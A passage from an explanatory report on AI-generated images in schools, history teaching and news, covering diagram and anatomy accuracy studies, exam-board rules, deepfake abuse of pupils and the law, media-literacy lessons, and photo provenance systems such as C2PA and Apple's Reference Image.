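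The memorials have had more success in getting help to protect their own collections. In October 2026 the German government promised €100,000 and Google's charitable arm €300,000 for a scheme that lets archives prove that a digitised document is unaltered. Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen* reports that the scheme combines a digital fingerprint of the file with a time stamp and the institution's signature, and that the Dachau and Flossenbürg memorials have already tested it. It can confirm that a scan is genuine, but it will not help Facebook users who never think to check.

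### Should history students generate pictures?

The American Historical Association, the main professional body for historians in the United States, has addressed what happens when students generate images of the past themselves. In its 2024 survey, 92.6% of 148 respondents said they would welcome guidance and sample wording for course rules on AI.

The American Historical Association's *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education*, published in August 2025, warns that AI can produce strikingly clear pictures of moments that never existed, and calls them "fabrications based on statistical patterns". Its main concern is false certainty. It says a good history class teaches students to work with the gaps in the record, while a sharp picture makes the past look fully known.

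A chart at the end nevertheless lists asking AI "to produce a historical image for a paper or presentation" among the acceptable uses. Students must mark the image clearly as AI-generated, discuss how they made it and keep it within the classroom. The committee offers the chart as a starting point that departments may change.

In March 2026 the American Historical Association (2026) published an objection by Mary Lewis, a historian of France at Harvard. Lewis agreed with the warning but was shocked by the chart. She argued that AI cannot produce historical images, "only simulations thereof".

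Part of this dispute is about the phrase "historical image", which can mean a picture made in the past or a later picture of the past. Students can make only the second kind. If the chart had said "an illustration of a historical scene", it would not have contradicted the principles so plainly. But the chart's conditions mostly protect viewers from being deceived, and Lewis is also concerned with what the student learns. A student who types a request has no source to interpret. The committee itself insists that expertise must come before reliance on AI, and a beginner who doesn't know what a French policeman wore in 1968 cannot tell whether the generator got the uniform right.

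Lewis had set a different task in a lecture course on modern French history in autumn 2024. Her students went to a Harvard library to see posters that art students in Paris had printed during the protests and general strike of May 1968. Each student photographed one poster and "updated" it to comment on the present. The students then wrote about what the new version made visible and what it lost by removing the poster from its time. Anyone who used AI had to hand in the prompts and write an extra paragraph on how giving up their labour affected the poster's critique. Nobody used it, though Lewis expects that to change.

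One student, Nicholas Frumkin, chose a poster of identical houses captioned, in Lewis's translation, "Propaganda Hits Home". Each house has an aerial in the shape of the Cross of Lorraine, the emblem of Charles de Gaulle's wartime Resistance. By 1968 de Gaulle was president, and the poster's makers used his emblem to criticize his control of the news. Frumkin's version was about TikTok. Comparing the two, he concluded that a single news outlet had far more power in 1968, when information could travel through only a few channels.

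Frumkin had to understand the original poster before he could change it, and anyone can compare his version with the one in the library. A student who generates a "1968 protest photograph" has no original to study or compare it with. However, Lewis describes only one course, at a university that owns the posters, and she did not compare her students' learning with that of students doing another task. Schools without such a collection could use digitised posters. For younger pupils, EDMO BELUX's *The illusion of the archive* offers a French-language teaching sheet on generated pictures of the past, prompted by the fake concentration camp images.

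### The case for making pictures of the past

Historians have long used pictures that no witness made. Schoolbooks contain drawings of Roman streets, museums build models of vanished villages, and television documentaries hire actors. The American Historical Association's committee itself recommends role-playing exercises, in which students speak as people from the past. It seems odd to let students play revolutionaries but forbid them to use generated pictures of revolutionaries.

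Pictures may also help draw people to history. Makhortykh (2026) observes in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that there has never been more good information about the Holocaust, yet memorial institutions struggle to get it to audiences. A vivid image might interest a pupil who would skip a page of text.

Experts can also guide what the program draws. DW reports that archaeologists at Pompeii have for the first time used AI to create an image reconstructing a victim of the eruption in 79 CE. A body's position and the objects beside it can support some parts of such a picture, and the archaeologists know which parts.

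Portraits of people who left no picture are a more difficult case. Mozelius, in *AI Generated Images for Education and Work Life*, cites a 2024 study by Berg and colleagues which concluded that having students create portraits of historical persons could add value to their learning. His own results suggest that such portraits can reveal little about a face. People on a Swedish course, most of them working in education, asked free generators for portraits of Greta Thunberg, Boris Johnson, their university's vice-chancellor and themselves. Some images of Thunberg and Johnson were recognisable, although one participant thought Thunberg looked about ten. Very few participants recognised themselves, and none of the pictures of the vice-chancellor was usable. The likeness depended on how many photographs of the person were in the training data. No photographs exist of a 14th-century miller, so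 a generator can follow a written description, if one survives, but must make up the rest from other people's faces. A teacher who wants a face for the miller could show the class five different ones to make it clear that nobody knows what he looked like.

Making a dead person speak goes further. In June 2026 the German Social Democratic Party used AI to give a voice to a woman whom the Nazis had persecuted, and other institutions are planning avatars of witnesses. Ginsburg (2026), in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*, calls this a sacrilege. An actor in a documentary also speaks words that somebody else wrote, but the audience can see that he is an actor. An avatar has the victim's face, so viewers can mistake newly written sentences for her testimony. An avatar that only played back a survivor's recordings would avoid this problem.

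### What pupils may remember

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on what pupils believe or remember after seeing generated pictures of history. The closest evidence is *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), in which 200 adults looked at a set of images and, after an unrelated task, saw them again either unchanged or altered by AI. Some groups saw the images turned into short videos. Those who saw videos made from altered images reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the unaltered images, and were somewhat more confident in them.

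Psychologists had already produced similar effects without AI. Faked photographs of a childhood hot-air balloon ride led some people to remember a ride they had never taken. False memories can also form without pictures. In a recent replication of a well-known study, 35% of participants came to falsely report that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children.

These experiments tested people's memories of things they had seen or supposedly lived through. A pupil has no memory of 1944 to distort, and a false picture might be her first image of a camp, so it could stick more firmly. But in a lesson, a teacher can explain what the picture is, and the participants had no such help. Groschek says that generated images have "very concrete consequences" for how people see the Nazi era, and she may well be right, but she has not measured them. Wagner has noticed attitudes that trivialise the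 Holocaust among some young visitors, and he links them to places where far-right thinking is dominant. Neither observation can separate the effect of the pictures from that of everything else those visitors have heard.

### What separates a reconstruction from a forgery

The false portrait of Peter Kraus is a forgery because it was presented as a photograph of him. The amount of guesswork does not distinguish it from an honest drawing of a Roman kitchen. The drawing may be mostly invention, while the portrait accompanied a story about a real man who did escape the death camps.

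A reconstruction is recognisable as later work, and its maker can say what evidence each part is based on. Restorers of damaged frescoes sometimes fill the gaps with fine hatching that blends in from across the room but is plain to see up close. A generated image shows the one button that archaeologists found and the twenty that the program added in the same crisp detail, so its maker has to explain the difference in words. The historian Jürgen Zimmerer told DW that pretending to have original footage makes something "seem clear that is not actually clear". A caption such as "the cloak is based on a find, the face is invented" lets viewers see what is uncertain.

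Because captions get lost, the picture's appearance matters as well. In a generated image, grain, scratches, faded greys and a white border add no information about how people lived in the 1940s and only suggest that somebody was there with a camera. Mareike Kelzenberg, a historian at the Sandbostel memorial, warns that AI fakes have begun to look deliberately blurred and grainy, which also hides their mistakes. A teacher can end up with the same look by accident, since three generators produced black-and-white photographs for most requests about the 1910s and 1930s, even though the prompts didn't ask for them. The teacher should ask for a drawing or a painting instead. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked SDXL for photorealism and got paintings, which a class could look at without mistaking them for historical records.

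## What should schools and universities allow, and what must they prevent?

A single rule for all AI-generated images would suit schools and universities badly. If a teacher labels an AI picture of a Roman street, pupils can treat it like a painting, knowing that nobody photographed the scene. A label does less for a diagram of the heart, because pupils rely on it to be correct and it can still be wrong. Schools and universities also have to decide what students may hand in, and what to do when pupils use AI to make sexual or humiliating pictures of people they know. Such a picture can hurt the person shown even if everyone knows it is fake.

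### Diagrams with the wrong labels

*CAGE* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI systems on 400 school diagrams in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics. Each request listed the labels that had to appear, such as nine organs for the digestive system. Text-recognition software measured how many of the labels appeared and were spelled correctly, and six people with experience in educational publishing or course design rated the appearance of a sample of the diagrams. The last row of the table is the paper's own method, in which an image model repaints a diagram drawn by a computer program.

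| Method | Labels spelled correctly | Looks (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Three open image models | 11–19% | 3.8–4.1 |
| Three commercial image models | 59–74% | 3.8–4.2 |
| Two language models writing code that draws the diagram | 96–97% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Code first, then repainting | 92% | 3.9 |

An image model draws letters the same way it draws everything else, by predicting what the picture should look like, so "mitochondria" can come out as "Mitochondra". Code sends the word to the computer's font software, which prints it exactly. But the test checked only whether the word appeared somewhere in the picture, so a heart diagram with "aorta" written beside the wrong vessel would have scored full marks.

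The 74% score is for single labels, and a whole diagram is less likely to be correct. If each of nine labels independently had a 74% chance of being right, all nine would be right in only about 7% of diagrams. At 97% per label, that would rise to about 76%. Mistakes probably cluster in the worst diagrams, so more diagrams may be flawless than these estimates suggest, but a teacher still has to read every label.

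Image models often draw the wrong number of objects in pictures for early arithmetic. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations*, tested nine models on sums from the first three school years. For 7 + 2 = 9, a picture might show seven red apples and two green ones. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, got 21.3% of the pictures right. Several of the stronger models got about half of the pictures with up to five objects right, but only a fifth to a quarter of those with six to ten. A simple program that placed ready-made icons got 98.3% right, but its task was easier because it received the exact numbers and grouping, while the image models had to work from a description. GPT-Image-1 is no longer OpenAI's newest image model, and newer ones may do better.

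Newer models still struggle with labels in harder pictures. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tested nine of them on 1,300 explanatory figures from scientific journals. A label scored only if its wording was exact, with half a point for being readable and half for being attached to the right part. GPT Image 2 scored 0.81 out of 1 for drawing the required objects but only 0.39 for the labels, and Nano Banana Pro scored 0.77 and 0.33. Most school diagrams are simpler than these figures, so the models should do better on them.

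Some errors in AI-generated science images are harder to see than bad spelling. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) lists invented parts, cell membranes drawn without their double layer, and reversed relationships. In diagrams of how cells send signals, a pointed arrow usually means that one molecule activates another, and a flat bar means that one blocks the other. An image that swaps the two symbols teaches the relationship backwards, and a pupil new to the subject is unlikely to notice.

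Teachers can avoid misspelled labels by asking for a picture without words and typing the labels themselves. Deciding where each label goes also helps them check the drawing.

### Anatomy pictures

Medical teachers have tested generated pictures more thoroughly than anyone else in education. *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 such tests. In one from 2024, 33 health professionals rated 110 pictures of normal and malformed hearts made by DALL-E 3. They judged 80.8% of the pictures incorrect or invented, and 78.1% unusable for teaching. In another, reviewers scored human-made illustrations of cornea transplants at 97.1% and those from two AI systems at 29.2% and 37.5%. ChatGPT-4o scored the same AI pictures much higher than the human reviewers did, so asking a chatbot to check a generated diagram is a weak safeguard.

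Detailed, clear images can hide anatomical errors. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, four of six generators matched the human-made pictures for detail and clarity. DALL-E did best on anatomical accuracy but scored only 0.80, compared with 2.00 for detail. *A Validity Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* describes skulls with skin and flesh left on the nose, and nerves that leave the body and branch into the air like trees.

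Many of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and the review found that newer versions generally produce better images, but a more recent test still gives reason for caution. *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education* asked GPT-5 for children's scans in 22 medical scenarios. In 19 of them, at least one radiologist accepted at least one image as good enough for teaching. More than three-quarters of the radiologists agreed on an image in only four scenarios, all of which showed fractures or bleeding in the head.

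Flawed pictures can be useful in teaching if the teacher knows exactly what is wrong with them. In *Learning ophthalmic anatomy with AI-generated visual resource*, students compared accurate pictures of the eye with AI-made ones that each contained a deliberate error. Students from outside medicine felt better about their learning and rated themselves more highly, but this is weaker evidence of learning than higher test marks. Experts had to check beforehand that every picture contained only the intended error, so the method saves less work than it seems to.

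### Who appears in the pictures

A worksheet showing six doctors can be anatomically accurate and still teach children a stereotype about who becomes a doctor. Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Representation in 3 Leading Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generators*, asked three generators for pictures of surgeons. None of the surgeons Midjourney drew were women, and only 1.8% of Stable Diffusion's were, although women make up roughly 15% of senior American surgeons. DALL-E 2 came close to the real proportions, so the same request can give very different results in different generators.

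One woman among seven surgeons on a classroom wall accurately reflects the profession today, but a teacher may prefer to show pupils that the job is open to all of them. She can ask for a mixed group, as publishers have long done when they commission drawings. But she has to notice the imbalance first, which is difficult when she sees one picture at a time, because a single white male surgeon looks ordinary.

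Software filters have not been shown to solve this. *SafeGen* (Dang, Nguyen and Pham, 2025) describes an educational system that screens requests for harmful content before generating images. It cites general image-quality scores as evidence of fairness, but those scores do not measure who appears in the images.

### Comics and artificial lecturers

There is little good evidence that generated pictures help people learn, because most studies evaluate the pictures without testing students. In *Data Comics for Education*, however, Shan, Echeverria and colleagues (2026) turned four charts about climate and energy into comic strips and tested 60 university students on a mix of charts and comics, with the same questions for each version. Students lost a third of a mark for each wrong answer to a four-choice question, so pure guessing would average zero. The median score was 0.75 with the comics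 and 0.33 with the ordinary charts. The gain was largest on questions about what the data meant, and smaller on those that only required finding a number.

People did most of the thinking behind these comics. A researcher picked out the main points in the data and planned the panels, and two colleagues checked the choices. The team generated the drawings with DALL-E 3, then added titles, notes and highlights. The result is good evidence for explaining a chart step by step, but it does not show that the AI drawings helped, since no group saw the same comics with human drawings or with none. Most of the students also studied science or technology, and nobody tested them again later.

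After the test, the researchers told the students that AI had helped make the comics and asked about ethical concerns. Of the 60 students, 45 were concerned about misinformation, 40 about bias and 37 about ownership, including the use of artists' work without credit. The questions named each concern and asked whether the student shared it, which probably raised the numbers. Even so, many students who had just learned more from the comics had doubts about how the team made them. A note on the slide listing which parts AI drew and who checked the facts would address some of those doubts.

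Universities can also use AI to generate the lecturer in a teaching video. *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (Gazis, Chamalidou and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on artificial presenters in free online courses. In one study it cites, 447 people learned about as much from AI-made teaching videos as from videos of human teachers, but felt less connected to the AI presenter. That loss may be acceptable for a short lesson on a fixed topic if it makes the lesson available in twenty languages. It matters more in a first-year course where students drop out when they feel that nobody knows them.

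Gazis and colleagues want universities to get informed consent before they copy a teacher's face or voice, and to tell students what is artificial. The consent agreement should also cover what happens if the teacher leaves or changes her mind about the content. Otherwise a university could use her likeness to teach material she no longer believes, even in a language she doesn't speak.

### Pictures that students hand in

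Examiners mark art portfolios to find out what students can do, so whether a generated picture is acceptable depends on what the course teaches. A design student developing a poster campaign might reasonably generate twenty rough ideas and explain why she rejected nineteen. A photography student who generates a portrait has skipped the lighting, the timing and the conversation with the sitter, which are most of what the course teaches.

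Three large examination bodies differ on what they allow. The College Board runs the American Advanced Placement exams, the International Baccalaureate offers a school diploma taught in many countries, and the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ) represents the main British exam boards.

| Body | Generated pictures in assessed work | What the student must supply |
|---|---|---|
| College Board, for AP Art and Design | Forbidden at every stage of making the work | A portfolio that includes 15 images showing practice, experiment and revision, with written explanations |
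| International Baccalaureate | Allowed if credited | A reference in the text and the bibliography, with the prompt and the date |
| JCQ | Allowed if acknowledged, but earns no marks for skills the student has not shown | The tool's name and the date, a saved copy of prompts and output that cannot be edited, and a short account of how the student used them |

The College Board's ban is the easiest to understand, and examiners don't have to work out how much of a picture is the student's. It also forbids uses that many artists would think harmless, such as generating a reference image for a pose. The International Baccalaureate treats a generated picture much like a quotation. Naming the generator is honest towards the examiner, but it doesn't identify the artists whose work shaped the picture, whereas citing a quotation identifies its author. JCQ's rule seems the most useful for teachers,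 because it requires the material they would need in a dispute. A student who hides AI use from a British exam board risks disqualification.

Records of the process help under all of these rules. A painter can show sketches and half-finished versions, and a photographer can hand in the frames taken just before and after the chosen one, as World Press Photo's finalists must. A dishonest student can generate sketches too, but a teacher who has watched the work develop over several weeks, or who asks the student to explain a choice and redo a small part of the work in class, gets evidence that is much harder to fake.

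### Generated proof of practical work

A student might also use a generated picture as false evidence of work she was supposed to do. A geography student could submit a photograph of a river she never visited, or a chemistry student a picture of a flask whose liquid has turned the correct shade of pink. Even if the picture matches what a properly done experiment would have produced, the student is falsely claiming to have done it. In a test using everyday photographs of damaged goods and receipts, people recognised only about half of the most convincing generated pictures, and a teacher with ninety reports to mark is unlikely to do better.

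British A-levels partly avoid this problem by relying on witnesses. In the sciences, teachers assess practical skills by watching students work in the laboratory, and in geography the school has to confirm that it gave students four days of fieldwork. Distance-learning courses can't do that so easily, but they can ask for the notebook and raw measurements along with the picture, or have students measure the same stretch of river on the same day and compare the results. A student who invented her figures would have to make them match those of students who were there. These checks can also catch a student who borrows a friend's genuine photograph, which no AI detector would flag.

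### Why a detector's score is poor grounds for discipline

Detectors miss many images from new generators and wrongly flag some real photographs, and a portfolio gives them many chances to go wrong. Suppose a detector wrongly flags only 1% of genuine pictures, and a student submits 15 of them. The chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

In a year group of 200 honest students, about 28 would have at least one picture wrongly flagged, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, a detector may repeatedly misjudge one student's style or the way her phone processes pictures. Fewer students would then come under suspicion, but some of them would have half a portfolio flagged.

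Even when a detector correctly flags an image, that may not prove misconduct, since ordinary editing programs now use AI for small retouches that the course rules may allow. A score such as "87% likely to be AI" also gives the student no specific claim to rebut. If she were told instead that her memory card has no shots taken just before or after the photo, she could answer by finding them.

An AI-image detector's score can justify a closer look at a student's work but not a penalty. Any penalty should rest on the files, the drafts and a conversation with the student.

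### Sexual images of classmates and teachers

Labels and detectors do almost nothing against fake sexual images because the humiliation doesn't depend on anyone believing them, as with the fake pornographic video of the journalist Rana Ayyub.

Surveys give a rough idea of how common deepfake nudes are. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, in which 6% of young people said they had been victims of deepfake nudes and 13% knew a victim. Melissa Stroebel, Thorn's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that one in 17 means at least one victim in every classroom. A class of 25 would have at least one on average, but if victims were spread at random, about one such class in five would have none. Real cases tend to involve several girls at the same school, so victims are probably more concentrated than a random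 spread would suggest.

It is less clear that the problem is growing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, asks high school students whether they have heard of such images of someone connected with their school. Marketplace (2024) reported that 15% had, and Common Sense Media put the share at 12% in the following year's survey. These figures also depend on how far news of each case travelled, so the fall doesn't prove that there were fewer victims.

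In Common Sense Media's autumn 2025 survey of 1,314 American teenagers, 8% said they had created AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). This includes pictures of celebrities and invented people, so 8% is not the share who had targeted a classmate. Two-thirds of all the teenagers worried at least somewhat that someone would make such images of them.

Adults are victims too. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Seven per cent had experienced such abuse since turning 18, meaning that someone had made or shared an image of them or threatened to release one. More men than women reported it (10.2% against 3.8%), but women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. The survey did not look at teachers specifically, but they work among hundreds of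 teenagers with phones, and their pictures are often on the school website.

### What one school did

In August 2025, pupils at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana, passed around AI-made nude images of a 13-year-old girl and her friends. According to Fortune (2025), which carried the Associated Press investigation, the girls asked a guidance counsellor for help and then the sheriff's deputy assigned to the school. The images were on Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after people view them. The adults could not find any images, and the principal doubted that they existed.

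That afternoon the girl saw a classmate showing one of the pictures on the school bus. She attacked a boy and invited others to join in. Taipei Times reports that the school removed her for more than ten weeks and sent her to an alternative school. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Boys at Her School Shared AI-Generated, Nude Images of Her* (2025), the police charged two of the boys accused of sharing the images. KPEL reports that in November the school board let the girl return on probation but kept the expulsion on her record. The district told CBS News that administrators and the deputy had begun investigating immediately. The family said it would sue.

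Without excusing the attack, we can fault the adults for treating a missing picture as a reason for doubt, when the service is designed to make pictures disappear. Several girls had described the same thing on the same day, which was enough reason to separate the pupils involved, call the parents and watch the bus. Schools should not try to collect the images as proof. British government advice tells staff never to copy, save or share such an image of a child, or ask a pupil to send it to them, because doing so can be illegal.

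Schools need to support the victims of sexual deepfakes as well as punish the pupils who share them. In a Center for Democracy and Technology survey described by K-12 Dive, 71% of American teachers said that pupils whom their school caught sharing sexual deepfakes in the 2023–24 school year were reported to the police, expelled or suspended for more than three days. The Center concluded that schools concentrated on penalties and gave victims too little attention. When a boy returns from a week's suspension, the girl in the images may have to sit beside him. She may need a different timetable, help getting copies removed, and a member of staff who already knows what happened.

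Many schools still seem unprepared for the misuse of AI-generated images. In *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, Banerji (2026) reports survey data showing that many American educators know little about the risk.

### What the law now covers

The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person online without consent, including AI-made ones, or to threaten to do so. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted.

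The Act would have helped only partly in Thibodaux. A 48-hour deadline does little about a message that vanishes within seconds, and a boy who only held up his phone on the bus had probably not published anything online in the Act's sense. The Act also doesn't cover pictures that humiliate without being sexual, such as a fake photograph of a teacher drunk in class, so a school needs its own rule against those. Other laws fill some of the gaps. Sexual images of minors can count as child sexual abuse material even if AI made them, which carries much heavier penalties. By early 2025, legislators in 39 American states had introduced 136 bills on intimate deepfakes, and *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (Curtis, 2026) describes two more that followed the Thibodaux case.

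Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also applies to suppliers who fail to take reasonable measures to prevent such use. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is too recent for anyone to know how well it works.

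The EU ban applies to companies and professional users, not to a 14-year-old who makes a picture at home. It is still the law most likely to help him, because it tries to keep the tools out of his reach before he does something that could give him a criminal record. Pupils come under national criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to share such images without consent, but children below the age of criminal responsibility cannot be prosecuted.

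### Bans on AI in school

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported that month. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages.

There is a reasonable case for such bans. A nine-year-old who generates an illustration for her story doesn't practise drawing, and a pupil who is still learning anatomy can't check a generated image of a heart for errors. A ban is also simple for teachers to enforce during lessons, and it gives a district time to write better rules.

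Bans on classroom use do much less to prevent sexual images. Schools already forbade harassment, and pupils can make the pictures on their own phones at home. A ban may even discourage a pupil from reporting a picture if she has used AI herself. It also prevents some useful lessons, such as one where pupils generate a cell diagram and check it for mistakes against a textbook. Teachers in New York and Los Angeles could still run a version of that lesson by supplying the flawed diagrams themselves.

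### Do lessons in spotting fakes work?

In Common Sense Media's survey, 44% of teenagers said that school had taught them "nothing" about identifying fake or AI-generated content. Short-term evidence on such lessons is encouraging. The Australian training nearly doubled people's accuracy with AI faces. In *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The lessons ranged from a written list of signs to a game and repeated practice with feedback. The best improved people's ability to tell real from fake by up to 13 percentage points, without making them distrust real pictures.

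It is less certain how long the benefit lasts. Guess and colleagues (2020) gave adults brief tips on judging headlines in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. Several weeks later, Americans were still somewhat better at judging them, but a group of well-educated Indians had lost the improvement. Lessons on the visual signs of a fake may become outdated even faster, because image generators change more quickly than headlines do.

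Teaching pupils to look for the source should stay useful for longer. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues gave American high school students six lessons in leaving a web page quickly to find out what others say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. Among the 499 students in the study, those who took the lessons improved more than those in ordinary classes. The tests covered websites and online claims, not generated pictures, but searching for a photograph's first appearance is much the same skill.

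None of these lessons would have helped the girl in Thibodaux, since the boys on the bus presumably knew the picture was fake. Among the teenagers who had seen AI sexual content, 23% told Common Sense Media that it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". Lessons for teenagers who think this should cover the harm to the person in the picture and the criminal charges that two boys their age have already faced. They should also teach victims whom to go to, because only 13% of the teenagers would feel comfortable talking to a teacher or school counsellor about a disturbing AI image.

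## Which technical safeguards exist, and how well do they hold up?

Searching for a photograph's first appearance takes time and sometimes fails, so camera makers and AI companies are trying to label pictures with their origin. Some attach a signed provenance record to the file, and some hide a watermark in the picture itself. AI companies also program their image generators to refuse certain requests.

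### How a provenance record works

Most provenance records follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Users see these records under the brand name Content Credentials. The coalition's steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) from IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA is an industry project, not a government or international standard.

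When a camera that supports the standard takes a photograph, it first uses a fixed formula to calculate a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, from the file's data. Repeating the calculation on the same file gives the same string, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. The camera then lists facts such as its model and the time, adds the fingerprint, and signs the list with a private key, a secret number stored inside the camera. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the list since. A certificate links the public key to a known product.

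Suppose the photographer then crops the picture in Photoshop. The file now has a new fingerprint, so Photoshop adds an entry of its own:

entry 1 = signed by the camera: [ fingerprint of photo 1, "taken with a camera", time ]

entry 2 = signed by Photoshop: [ fingerprint of photo 2, "cropped", fingerprint of entry 1 ]

Entry 2 contains the fingerprint of entry 1, so nobody can alter the camera's entry later without breaking the link. A reader's software calculates the picture's fingerprint, compares it with the newest entry, checks each signature, and looks up the certificates on C2PA's list of trusted certificates. If someone has since changed the picture in a program that does not support the standard, the fingerprints will not match.

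The reader normally has only the finished picture, so her software cannot recalculate the original's fingerprint. She has to trust that Photoshop listed its changes correctly. C2PA tries to justify that trust by vetting products before adding them to the trusted list. Apple (2026) considers this inadequate, because an attacker could compromise any program in the chain and "a viewer has no way to detect such a failure".

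### One news photograph from camera to reader

Helge Svela, who runs the Norwegian media network Medieklyngen, has described how this should work for news (Arnesen, 2025, *Det er ikke mulig å bevise hvor bildet mitt kommer fra*). A reader would see that a Leica took the picture, that someone adjusted light and shadow in Photoshop, that the picture passed through a news agency's server, and which outlet published it. Only the first of these steps is reasonably safe today.

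A photographer might take a picture of a demonstration in Oslo with a Leica that signs the file. Photoshop then adds an entry to the signed record, and an editor at the agency crops the picture and writes a caption. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* notes that such routine edits are honest but still change the file's fingerprint. If the agency's software does not support the standard, it may drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the picture, which could make a genuine photograph look tampered with.

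A newspaper then licenses the picture. Its publishing system makes several versions for different screens, and each one needs its own signature. The servers that deliver the web page may also strip embedded data unless they are configured to keep it. IPTC advises publishers to remove the old record deliberately, because the tools for deleting only sensitive details, such as the photographer's location, do not yet work well everywhere. The publisher then signs a new record containing only what it will vouch for. Readers then learn that the newspaper stands behind the picture, but they must trust the newspaper that it came from a Leica.

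Most readers will not see the record even if it survives, because browsers do not show it without a plug-in. LinkedIn displays a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid records, but the copy it shows no longer contains the record, so nobody can check that copy elsewhere. Taking a screenshot also creates a new file with no record.

In February 2025, Svela said that no news outlet was fully using the technology yet and that he wanted 80% of Norwegian media to adopt it during 2026. France Télévisions now signs its daily news broadcast. A publisher's certificate costs from hundreds to a few thousand euros a year, but IPTC says most of the expense comes from integrating signing into a newsroom's existing systems.

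### What a valid record proves

An intact record is good evidence that a particular kind of device made the file and that trusted software made the listed changes, but it does not prove that the scene was real. A signed camera can photograph a generated image on a screen, and the record will correctly show that a camera took the picture. The record will also be valid for a staged scene or a genuine photograph with a false caption.

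A record can still help to expose a false caption. If the soldier who posed with Saddam Hussein in 2003 had used a camera that made such a record, its date would have shown that the prisoner was not Maduro, but only if the record had survived 22 years of copying and reposting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a record is evidence when present, but that its absence shows nothing.

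Sony has tried to detect photographs of screens. GadgetBond's *Sony launches Camera Verify to prove photo authenticity* (2026) reports that the service launched on 2 December 2026. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* explains that the camera records extra information when it takes a picture, which Sony can use to check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. The photographer uploads the picture and gets a report to share as a link. Sony states that the service does not verify whether claims about what a photo shows are true.

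Attackers can also target the signing itself. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued after a user found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture it had not taken. Revoking certificates stops further misuse, but it also removes evidence of authenticity from every genuine photograph signed with them.

### Apple's separate system

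The iPhone is one of the world's most widely used cameras, so Apple's choices affect how many photographs can carry a record of their origin. In September 2026, Apple introduced Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that does not use the C2PA standard.

Signing starts earlier than in most cameras. Each image sensor creates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. In Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own software from altering the pixels, and signs the raw data before the rest of the phone receives it. A hacked phone therefore cannot substitute a different picture before signing, as it could if signing happened only after processing.

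Apple also dates photographs using its own signed time stamps, because a user could change the phone's clock. The phone requests a stamp from Apple roughly every 15 minutes and keeps the latest one, then requests another after taking a photograph. If the earlier stamp reads 14:00 and the later one 14:06, the photograph was taken between those times.

If the photographer wants to prove that a picture is authentic, the phone sends the raw data to Apple's servers. The servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result. Apple says nobody, including its own staff, can see the picture during this process. The photographer then has an ordinary photograph, which she can edit freely, and a Reference Image of what the sensor captured. A person erased from the photograph still appears in the Reference Image.

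Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS has argued for such a camera mode for more than a decade. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls Apple's capture method the most reliable so far, though he notes that Apple briefed him before the launch. An AI model also checks whether the raw data look like the output of a genuine Apple sensor. Gregory points out that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this check covers photographs of screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection.

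The system's reach is small for now. It works on two expensive phones, and iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports restrictions at launch in China and the EU. Users also have to switch it on, and photographers tend not to use tools that need manual action, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026), which summarizes an October PetaPixel article. TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026) reports that Apple has adopted Google's watermark for pictures made or altered with its own AI features.

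### How a hidden watermark works

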